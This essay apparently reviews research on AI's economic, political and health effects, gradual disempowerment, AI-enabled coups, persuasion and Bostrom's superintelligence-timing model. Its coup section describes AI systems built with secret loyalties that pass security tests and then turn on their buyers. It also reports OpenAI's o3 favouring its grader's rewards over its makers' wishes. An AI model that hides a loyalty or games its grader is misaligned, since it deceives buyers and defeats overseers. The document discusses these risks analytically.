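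Part of the explanation is that firms use AI widely but not deeply. In a survey for the Banque de France, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, and that 31% of those users, or about a fifth of all firms that size, had already seen productivity gains. American executives also report gains, but Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that measured gains lag behind those the executives perceive. The gains seem to come more from new products and higher demand than from cutting costs, which is better for employees.

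If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, labour's share of income would probably fall. It has fallen in America, where the Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. But most of the decline since 2000 happened before 2015, and generative AI cannot have caused that part. The record low is consistent with Hinton's prediction, but whatever was already lowering the share could also explain it.

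### What users gain and lose

Wages and GDP leave out much of what people gain from free services. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites research that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and to households from good internet access. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) asked Americans whether they would give up generative AI for a month in return for various sums of money. Users wanted about $98 on average, though the typical user might ask for much less. That average implies a benefit of about $97 billion across the country in 2024, or roughly 0.3% of American GDP.

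Saving time at work does not necessarily lead to higher pay. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average, but the researchers ruled out an average effect larger than about 2% on earnings or hours. The study covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and the agents of 2026 can do far more. Still, it is unusually good because it measures what workers earned rather than how productive they felt.

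In education, AI's effects depend heavily on how students use it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems, but later scored 17% worse on an exam without it than students who had never had it. A version that gave teacher-written hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the drop in exam scores. In Nigeria, a World Bank trial of after-school English lessons with a chatbot raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations in six weeks, a large effect for such a short programme. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so the chatbot may account for only part of the gain.

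Medical advice shows a similar gap between how well AI performs alone and how much it helps people. Bean and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,300 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the same descriptions directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who consulted the chatbots named one less than 35% of the time and did no better than a group using whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Users often left out important details or overlooked a correct suggestion. They may get better questions from newer models.

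The results were better when clinicians used the AI. Korom and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where an AI system checked clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study found no significant difference in how patients recovered. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, also took part in the research. Even so, this is some of the most relevant evidence for the typical person, who lives in a country with far fewer doctors per head than Britain.

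As for harms outside work, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who chose to use it more ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The assigned kinds of use had much weaker and less consistent effects. Because the experiment didn't randomly assign how long people used the chatbot, it's unclear whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people used it more.

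### How far the record reaches

Machines have been replacing workers for more than two centuries without causing permanent mass unemployment, as optimists often point out. Workers kept their value by moving to tasks that machines could not do, and even the end of Engels' pause depended on machines that still needed people to run them. This history is therefore good evidence about machines that leave some tasks to people, but much weaker evidence about AI that can do nearly everything.

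Today's calm job market is also weak evidence about what comes later. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation within 20 years, wages rise slightly before they collapse, while in their slow scenario wages rise without collapsing. An economist could not easily tell the two apart from the first few years of data. Early data have misled good economists before. As Smith recalls, Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had had no more economic impact than the fax machine. An information-technology boom was already raising American productivity when he wrote that.

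The 19% gap among young Americans might be the first stage of a general collapse, but pessimists make a similar mistake when they assume it is. Firms that stop training beginners will eventually run short of experienced staff, and if AI still helps those staff, employers will have a reason to hire beginners again. A shortage of first jobs is also a different problem from most people becoming poorer, as Hinton predicts, since most workers already have a job and their employment has held up.

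The wage record also leaves out the bargaining power earlier workers had when no machine could do their jobs. In 1889, London's dockers struck for about a month and won a minimum of sixpence an hour. Their employers gave in partly because ships full of cargo were waiting in the Thames and no machine could unload them.

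## Could most people lose political power?

The dockers won because London needed their work, and some researchers think governments treat their citizens well for a similar reason. A modern state needs people to earn the incomes it taxes, run its offices and serve in its army. If AI could do all this, a government would lose much less by neglecting or mistreating its people. People could lose their say in how the country is run even if they stayed well off and every AI system obeyed its owners.

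Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work and spending, and a general strike halts half of both. The government loses 40% of its revenue and has to negotiate. If only 10% of its revenue comes from people and the rest from AI companies, the same strike costs it 5%.

*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a LessWrong post, argues that factory work, broad taxes and mass armies gave ordinary citizens unusual leverage, but accepts that there is no agreed theory of what caused democracy. It is uncertain how much of democracy this leverage explains. Being needed also helps people only if they can refuse to cooperate, which enslaved cotton workers could not do.

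### Economy, culture and state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument most fully. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, but also without trying, because the systems cannot run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think the unintended influence matters more, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

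Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, so firms mostly produce what people want. People can afford these things mainly because they work. If their pay collapses, and firms also let AI choose investments and suppliers, people's wishes will have less effect on what the economy produces. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to a faster competitor. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on dividends or state benefits but no longer decide much. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy, and some people cannot afford necessities.

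For an economy to serve only machines, shareholders would have to lose control of the companies they own, or the law would have to let AI systems own property. An economy that served only a few thousand very rich people would require neither, so it is the more plausible danger if AI stays under control.

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a kind of evolution. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. AI can now write, select and pass on ideas itself, which weakens this protection. Their example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now make an unrelated model, Meta's Llama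 3.1, behave like Sydney. The harm was small, and the personality spread only because people found it interesting enough to write about, so this is weak evidence that culture could evolve without people.

The state relies on people to enforce, write and interpret its laws, as well as to pay taxes. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so a ruler has to be careful. AI could replace many of them and identify protest organisers before a protest began. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, they might become too complicated for citizens to challenge without AI's help.

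Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to correct the economy would shift the burden onto the state. If the government taxed the owners of AI and paid everyone an income, citizens would become dependent on it just as it stopped depending on them. These transfers could prevent mass poverty, but they might also leave people with less power.

This argument is convincing for a world in which AI and robots do nearly everything, but much less so for the years before that. While AI still needs people for some essential tasks, those people could have more leverage than ever. For example, a strike by the electricians who maintain data centres would be very hard to ignore, although it might win little for anyone else.

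### The comparison with oil

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect companies to stop hiring beginners and then lay off staff from the bottom up. Employment has fallen among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, which fits the first step, but there is little sign of the later layoffs. Their main concern is what governments will do once most of their revenue comes from AI. Schools, roads and fair courts pay for themselves today because they make citizens more productive. A government that relied on AI revenue would get little back from them, and so would have less reason to provide them, much as some oil-rich governments neglect their people because they don't need their taxes. Economists call the poor record of such countries the resource curse.

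Drago and Laine cite a comparison of two oil-rich autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, each country had natural-resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats share oil money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine respond that surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear.

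Norway has done far better than either. It gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. But it had been a stable democracy with little corruption for decades before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti, in a 2019 study that Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

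Political scientists disagree about whether oil generally harms democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil did not usually make them more autocratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears only from about 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends heavily on who collects the money. A government that owned the dominant AI company would resemble an oil state more closely than one that taxed hundreds of competing firms.

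AI could be worse than oil because it doesn't run out and could replace soldiers and officials too. Norway shows that a good democracy can survive a huge windfall, but it still needs its people as nurses, engineers and taxpayers, so it doesn't show that a democracy can survive when its people are no longer needed. On the other hand, if AI increased output many times over, even a selfish ruler could keep everyone comfortable with a small fraction of it, as Oman's sultan did with oil. People would be well off, but they would have no way to make the ruler keep sharing.

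### A small group seizing power

AI could also take power away from people quickly. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes how a few people, or even one, might use AI to take over a country. Even dictators today need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize control of the Soviet Union, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

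A leader with AI soldiers and officials that obeyed only him would not face this problem. Developers could also build a secret loyalty into AI systems that a government or army later bought, so that the systems passed every security test and then turned against their buyer. A few insiders might also keep the best AI for themselves and use it for hacking, strategy and weapons design to get ahead of everyone else. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely plotters, and thinks a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

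The risk of a coup falls somewhat as the risk of misalignment rises. A plotter needs AI that reliably does what he wants, and in the experiments with OpenAI's o3, the model increasingly favored whatever its grader rewarded over what the company's leaders preferred. An army of such systems would be risky to use in a coup. Better alignment would make extinction less likely, but it would also make a coup easier unless someone checked whom the systems obeyed.

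No coup of this kind has happened, and taking over a large country would probably require far more capable robots or weapons than exist now. As safeguards, Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to audit their models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

### How well AI persuades

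A group that controlled AI might not need soldiers if it could change what people believed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI was reliably more persuasive than the human experts, who included world-championship debaters, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. It also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers. Its advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited AI to writing at human speed and length, coached experts could match it.

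Beating a debater is different from changing a country's politics, because most people never have a long conversation with a political campaign. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) stress in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that a message has to reach people as well as convince them. If an openly persuasive conversation moved a voter's opinion by 20 percentage points, but only 2% of voters agreed to have one, average opinion would move by 0.4 points. If half of all voters used a secretly biased chatbot that moved them by 1 point, average opinion would move by 0.5 points. Shifts of that size could matter in a very close vote, but they are far from mass mind control. If the biased chatbot moved its users by 10 points instead, it would be far more dangerous, because average opinion would move by 5 points.

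Rival parties can use AI too. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, whichever party they supported. If all parties have similar tools, much of the effect may cancel out. The danger would be greater if one government or company controlled the chatbots that most people relied on for news and advice. A short experiment cannot show the effects of years of such control.

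### The "permanent underclass"

In San Francisco, people who fear losing all influence talk about falling into a "permanent underclass." According to City Journal's *The Permanent Underclass Is Already Here*, the phrase began as a joke among technology workers about how many months they had left to get rich before AI took their jobs. The blogger Scott Alexander attributes much of this talk to status anxiety, since the people worrying are mostly well off. In *Open Thread 415*, he writes that the serious concerns are about democracy, freedom and inequality, more than about personal poverty.

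*Against the permanent underclass*, another LessWrong post, questions whether such an underclass would be permanent. Industrial workers gained power through unions, strikes and sometimes revolution in less than a century. Rome's senators reduced many free farmers to dependence, but eventually lost power to the soldiers who protected them. Today's rich might also lose control to their AI systems or to whoever commands them, so a programmer has good reason not to count on shares in an AI company. These examples offer most people little comfort, because strikes work only while someone needs the strikers' work, and the farmers' descendants were still tied to the land after the senators had gone.

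Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, also objects to the idea of a permanent underclass and thinks institutions can still shape the outcome. In *Seb Krier* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post, he argues that the "rules of the game" matter more than ever once AI makes it easy for people to get what they want, because society can no longer rely on inefficiency to restrain them. He also thinks AI can help improve those rules. For example, a local councillor could have a thousand AI agents working for them, but residents would have better tools to hold the councillor to account. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes a decentralised future in which AI makes it practical for very large numbers of people to bargain with each other.

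AI can help people organise a campaign or read a budget, which oil never could, so Krier identifies something that Drago and Laine's comparison leaves out. Dispersed citizens often lose to small, well-organised interests because organising takes so much time. However, a resident who can prove that the council is corrupt still needs a court or an election that can remove it. People who can pay for more computing power can also run more AI agents. Krier's reply therefore depends on law and voting rights surviving after citizens lose their economic leverage.

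Alexander (2025), replying to an essay by Laine that became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, finds it "pretty likely" that a government with plenty of its own AI would be too strong to overthrow, and that democratic rules would continue. Voters who now tolerate great fortunes because the economy needs investors might tax those fortunes heavily once it no longer did. Owners also have a reason to preserve the law, because their shares would be worthless without courts to enforce property rights. The record of democracies that found oil also supports his view.

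Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report, is less confident. In an interview introduced by Zershaaneh Qureshi, she describes how elections, courts and the right to strike could continue to exist formally but have little effect. When a government loses an election, it leaves office partly because officials and soldiers would stop obeying it if it stayed. AI might replace those officials and soldiers, so a constitution that depends on them is less secure than its age suggests.

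Even durable voting rights would not protect the typical person, because most people don't live in a democracy. Just over a quarter of humanity does, down from almost half in 2016, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Much of the fall is probably due to India, which one widely used index no longer counts as a democracy, but the share would be below half even if India were included. The median person's main protection may be the government's need for workers and its fear of unrest. That person could lose political power more easily than a Norwegian could, though they have less of it to lose.

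Another reply is that many people without economic leverage are safe today. Pensioners can't strike, yet rich countries spend heavily on their pensions and health care. Severely disabled people and young children also have legal rights in most countries. This is strong evidence that governments don't care only about people who make them money. But pensioners vote, their working children would be angry if the state abandoned them, and nearly everyone hopes to grow old. If nobody's work mattered, people without leverage would no longer have a majority of workers to defend them. Norms of decency might still be enough, particularly if helping everyone became cheap, but no society has tested this.

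Given these replies, a loss of power is far from certain, especially in established democracies. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho calls the collapse of democratic institutions a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very serious one. But the AI researcher Andrew Critch, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, gives a 50% chance that people will gradually hand over control to AGI in a way that ends in extinction.

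### Would global regulation help?

Strict limits on AI could preserve people's leverage, but only if they kept AI from replacing most workers, officials and soldiers. A treaty that banned superintelligence but allowed AGI would leave nearly all of the problem unsolved. Ordinary safety rules would do even less, since a perfectly safe AI system can still take someone's job. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* is deeply pessimistic about building AGI soon, and it doubts that regulation would stop companies from replacing workers or governments from using AI for surveillance.

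Most of the specific remedies are domestic. A legislature can require human officers for the use of force at home, guarantee courts access to the government's AI systems, and give citizens shares in AI companies that a later government could not easily take back. Policy Circle's *AI oligarchy could break democracy's old bargain* suggests putting workers on company boards, as Germany does, and describes Carvalho's interest in choosing some legislators by lot, which makes them harder to buy. Such reforms would protect against a domestic coup better than a treaty would, and a global regulator could itself concentrate power. The reforms would also be easier to win now, while governments still need their citizens.

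International agreement matters mainly because countries compete. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. An army that keeps humans in charge might also fear losing to one that doesn't. Agreements on particular uses, such as autonomous weapons, could ease this pressure without limiting AI in general. Such agreements would do little for people in countries that build no advanced AI. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that the better AI works for its makers, the more disruption these countries could face. Neither safer models nor constitutional reform in America would give their citizens a say in how American companies use AI.

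## What could ordinary people gain, and what risk would it justify?

People who have no say in how American companies use AI could still gain a lot from it, for instance if it led to a cheap cure for malaria or dementia. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence is therefore not safe either. He calculates that building superintelligence could raise the life expectancy of people alive today even if it were more likely than not to kill them all.

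### The hoped-for gains

Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure all diseases and make old people young again, for example by regrowing the brain cells that Alzheimer's destroys. It might also help countries avoid wars and defend themselves against engineered pandemics. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes for a century of scientific progress in a decade, as the mathematician Olle Häggström recounts in *Full speed ahead!* Another hope is material abundance. In Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation, output eventually doubles about every four years, though people who own little might not share in it.

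The gains so far are much smaller, such as fewer diagnostic errors at clinics in Nairobi. The best current test of whether AI can discover medicines is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. Existing drugs can slow the disease but not reverse it. Insilico Medicine used AI to design the molecule and to choose the protein it acts on, which nobody had previously linked to fibrosis.

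In an early trial with 71 patients, those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. This is encouraging, but each average comes from fewer than twenty people, and twelve weeks is too short to show whether the effect lasts. AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the researchers called for longer trials with more patients from around the world.

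In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib. Regulators normally require a large trial of this kind before they approve a drug. The company plans to give 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres either rentosertib or a placebo for a year. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of the trial if things go well. Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that its fastest projects took 9 to 18 months to produce a candidate drug, but afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic", according to Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026).

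Suppose a drug takes one year to discover and eight years to test. If AI could discover it overnight, patients would get it in eight years instead of nine. Trials are hard to speed up because nobody can observe a year of lung function in less than a year. AI might help more by choosing better drugs to test. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so if better choices raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines. A superintelligence might predict a drug's effects well enough to make long trials unnecessary, but regulators would first need good reason to trust its predictions.

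New medicines also take time to reach the typical person. Ten years after effective combinations of HIV drugs arrived in 1996, most Africans who needed them were still going without.

There is much less evidence that AI can stop ageing, which Bostrom's argument mostly relies on. Insilico Medicine reports that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six "ageing clocks", which use measurements of the body to estimate its age. It is unclear whether lowering these estimates makes anyone live longer.

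### A 97% risk of death

Bostrom assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is just over 30. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the same as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years on average.

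Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Life expectancy after a launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. The general condition for a launch to raise life expectancy, adjusted for quality of life, is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch, while *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good life is in each case. The formula works because a constant yearly risk *m* gives a life expectancy of 1/*m* years, so people can expect *q*₀/*m*₀ quality-adjusted years without superintelligence and (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ with it.

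| Life expectancy after success | Highest acceptable risk if life is half as good | If life is equally good | If life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| 60 years | None | 33% | 67% |

If superintelligence extended people's remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest justifiable risk would drop to 33%. Bostrom's formula also covers cases where life gets worse, as it could if people ended up poor or powerless, though he gives no figures for them. By his formula, 20 extra years would not justify any risk if life became half as good.

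The high thresholds also depend on how likely the cures are. If survivors have a 10% chance of getting 1,400 years and otherwise get the usual 40, the threshold is 77%. It falls to 25% if the chance is 1%, and to about 3% if the chance is 0.1%. Someone who doubts that radical life extension is likely can therefore accept Bostrom's formula and still reject a launch at almost any serious level of risk. Bostrom acknowledged, in replies to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, that he had picked the 1,400 figure somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

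### How long to wait

Companies could also launch superintelligence later, after more safety research. Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. After one year it is 18%, so the chance of surviving a launch has risen from 80% to 82%, or by one fortieth. But in Bostrom's model, one person in forty dies during that year, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel out. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year raises the chance of survival from 50% to 55%, or by a tenth, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. The best delay in years is

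(1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it (about 0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth a year). If the result is negative, it is best to launch at once. This gives eight months for the 20% risk and just over nine years for the 50% risk.

Waiting brings little benefit if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. The best delay is longest when the risk is high and research makes slow but useful progress.

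In these results, a year of life in the distant future counts as much as a year now. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3%, at which a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as one today.

| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay without discounting | Best delay with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
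| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years |
| 80% | 10% | 14 years | 16 years |

Discounting matters even more for the choice between launching now and never. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18, so the threshold falls from 97% to about 44%. If life after a launch were twice as good, the threshold would be about 72%. The 97% figure holds only if people care as much about their lives in the year 3000 as about next year.

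Bostrom's model also overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, because a constant risk of that size gives an average of 40 more years of life. The actual figure is about 0.75%, or 170,000 deaths a day, since most people are young or middle-aged and will probably live for decades. If we put a death rate of 0.9% into his formula, to allow for people getting older during the wait, the best delay in the first example grows from eight months to nearly ten years. This weakens his case for short delays.

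### A brief pause near the end

Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built a system capable of AGI but before they deploy it widely. Safety researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing what it will be like, and use it in their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, at 25% for the next year, and more slowly after that.

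If the risk is 50% at the start of the pause, it falls to about 35% after 0.3 years and about 26% after 1.3 years. If it then falls by only 5% a year, further waiting does more harm than good in the model, so launching is best even with roughly a one-in-four chance of killing everyone. Many of the best pauses in Bostrom's results last exactly 0.3 or 1.3 years, which is when he assumes that research slows down. The model therefore doesn't provide independent evidence for a brief pause, though it is plausible that researchers would learn most from a finished system.

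Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, it is best to speed up development to reach the productive stage of safety research sooner. He also favours using safety tests instead of a fixed date to decide when to launch, though this helps only if companies are willing to wait when a system fails the tests. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

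### Good on average, probably fatal

At a 90% risk, life expectancy after a launch is 0.1 × 1,400, or 140 years. This is three and a half times the 40 years people have now, so launching is the better choice under the simple model. But the 140 years is an average of a 90% chance that everyone dies immediately and a 10% chance that people live for about 1,400 years.

Bostrom's calculation takes the probability of disaster as given and weighs it against the possible benefits, so it does not answer people who think superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal. Someone could accept a 90% estimate of disaster and still want to launch, or refuse to take a 20% risk without believing that disaster was likely.

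Most people are more cautious about their lives than a simple average implies. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. He allows for this in some of his models with a standard measure of risk aversion from health economics, which makes the value of *L* years proportional to *L* to the power 0.74. Doubling a lifespan then makes it 1.67 times as valuable, so someone with these preferences would still accept up to a 40% chance of death in return for twice as many years. That seems much more reckless than most people are. In the simple model, this much risk aversion lowers the threshold only from 97% to 93%.

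A commenter on LessWrong tested the argument with a different bargain, in which 97% of people are certain to die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. For people alive today, the simple model rates this bargain the same as a 97% risk of killing everyone, yet most people would find it monstrous. The commenter thinks the original gamble is even worse, because if it fails, nobody is left to have children. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only which choice raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing some people may differ morally from letting technology advance. Both replies are reasonable, but the first means the 97% threshold alone cannot justify a launch.

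### Whose lives count

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, so the loss of all future generations makes no difference to his results. Häggström finds this choice irresponsible, especially because Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the huge number of people who might live in the future. He fears that policymakers and company leaders will use the paper to justify rushing AI development, while Bostrom can say he was only exploring one point of view.

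Counting future people greatly lowers the risk worth accepting. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people should accept more. Another commenter on LessWrong repeated Bostrom's calculation for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. This would reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%, and their life expectancy from about 1,120 years to about 1,008.

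Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people aren't all that matters but deserve some weight, and that governments in practice care much more about living citizens than about distant generations. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also opposes giving extinction such extraordinary moral weight that AI is set apart from other policy questions. Still, people can care about humanity's survival without caring equally about everyone who might ever live, and the commenter's calculation shows that even a modest sacrifice for humanity's survival is enough to justify much longer delays.

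Even among the living, people would gain very different amounts relative to what they could lose. If the cures gave everyone 20 extra years, an 80-year-old with eight years left could accept a 71% risk, but a ten-year-old with 65 years left could accept only 24%. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving priority to the worst off therefore favours speed.

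That argument depends on poor people getting the treatments. A LessWrong commenter asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires got to live for 1,400 years. The world's average lifespan would rise by about four hours, while everyone would still face the risk of extinction. If the treatments reached fewer than half the world's people, the median person might gain no extra years. Bostrom accepts that citizens of leading countries might benefit more than others, but he leaves that question aside in his paper.

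Other commenters objected that people might not need superintelligence to live longer. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify a slower approach. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. But he thinks progress on anti-ageing has been slow so far, and he doesn't estimate how likely a breakthrough is. AI far short of superintelligence helped to discover rentosertib, which gives the objection some support. A ban on superintelligence that still allowed such tools would prevent some future cures, but not all.

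### Asking the patient

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Häggström's main objection is that surgeons need their patients' consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent, but doesn't insist on everyone, because that would amount to a ban.

He guesses, without survey evidence, that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom thinks people who feel that 70 or 80 years is enough are picturing extra years of frailty rather than youth. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up no more than a month of their remaining year for excellent health. That suggests that very old people value their remaining time highly, but it doesn't show that they would risk it, or their grandchildren's lives, for a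 chance of centuries more.

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a similar criticism on LessWrong. He argued that people want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and that Bostrom's analysis ignores such wishes, as if a social planner could order the operation without consulting the patient. Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the risks, and that the decision about superintelligence will probably not come from an ideal or fully legitimate process. That is a good reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström, because a surgeon who has worked out that an operation is worth the risk still needs the patient's permission.

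## What probabilities do experts and forecasters give?

Expert estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe vary widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, considers it effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Most AI researchers are much closer to LeCun, and their typical answer in surveys is 5% or 10%.

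### What AI researchers answer

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the best-known survey, which they published in a journal two years later as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. Each saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The 2024 preprint gives the exact results.

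| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |

People who got the last question, about extinction from losing control of AI, gave a median twice as high as people asked about extinction by AI in general. These answers are inconsistent, because the general risk includes the risk from losing control. The median was perhaps higher because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities.

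Most respondents (68%) thought good long-run outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

Estimates may have risen. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in 2023. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey with a median of 10% for extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. This is apparently the 2024 round of Grace's survey that AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions.

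Results also depend on who takes part. Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. People who had attended conferences on AGI gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%, while the most-cited AI researchers gave it 8%. Grace and colleagues tried to avoid attracting only worried people by paying respondents and revealing little about the subject in advance. Only about a tenth of their respondents had thought extensively about AI's social effects.

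This makes the sample more representative, but it also means most answers came from people who had not studied the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* likewise found that many skilled AI researchers know little about the central ideas of AI safety. In Grace's survey, respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates. This could be because studying the arguments makes people worry or because worried people are more likely to study them, and the survey can't show which.

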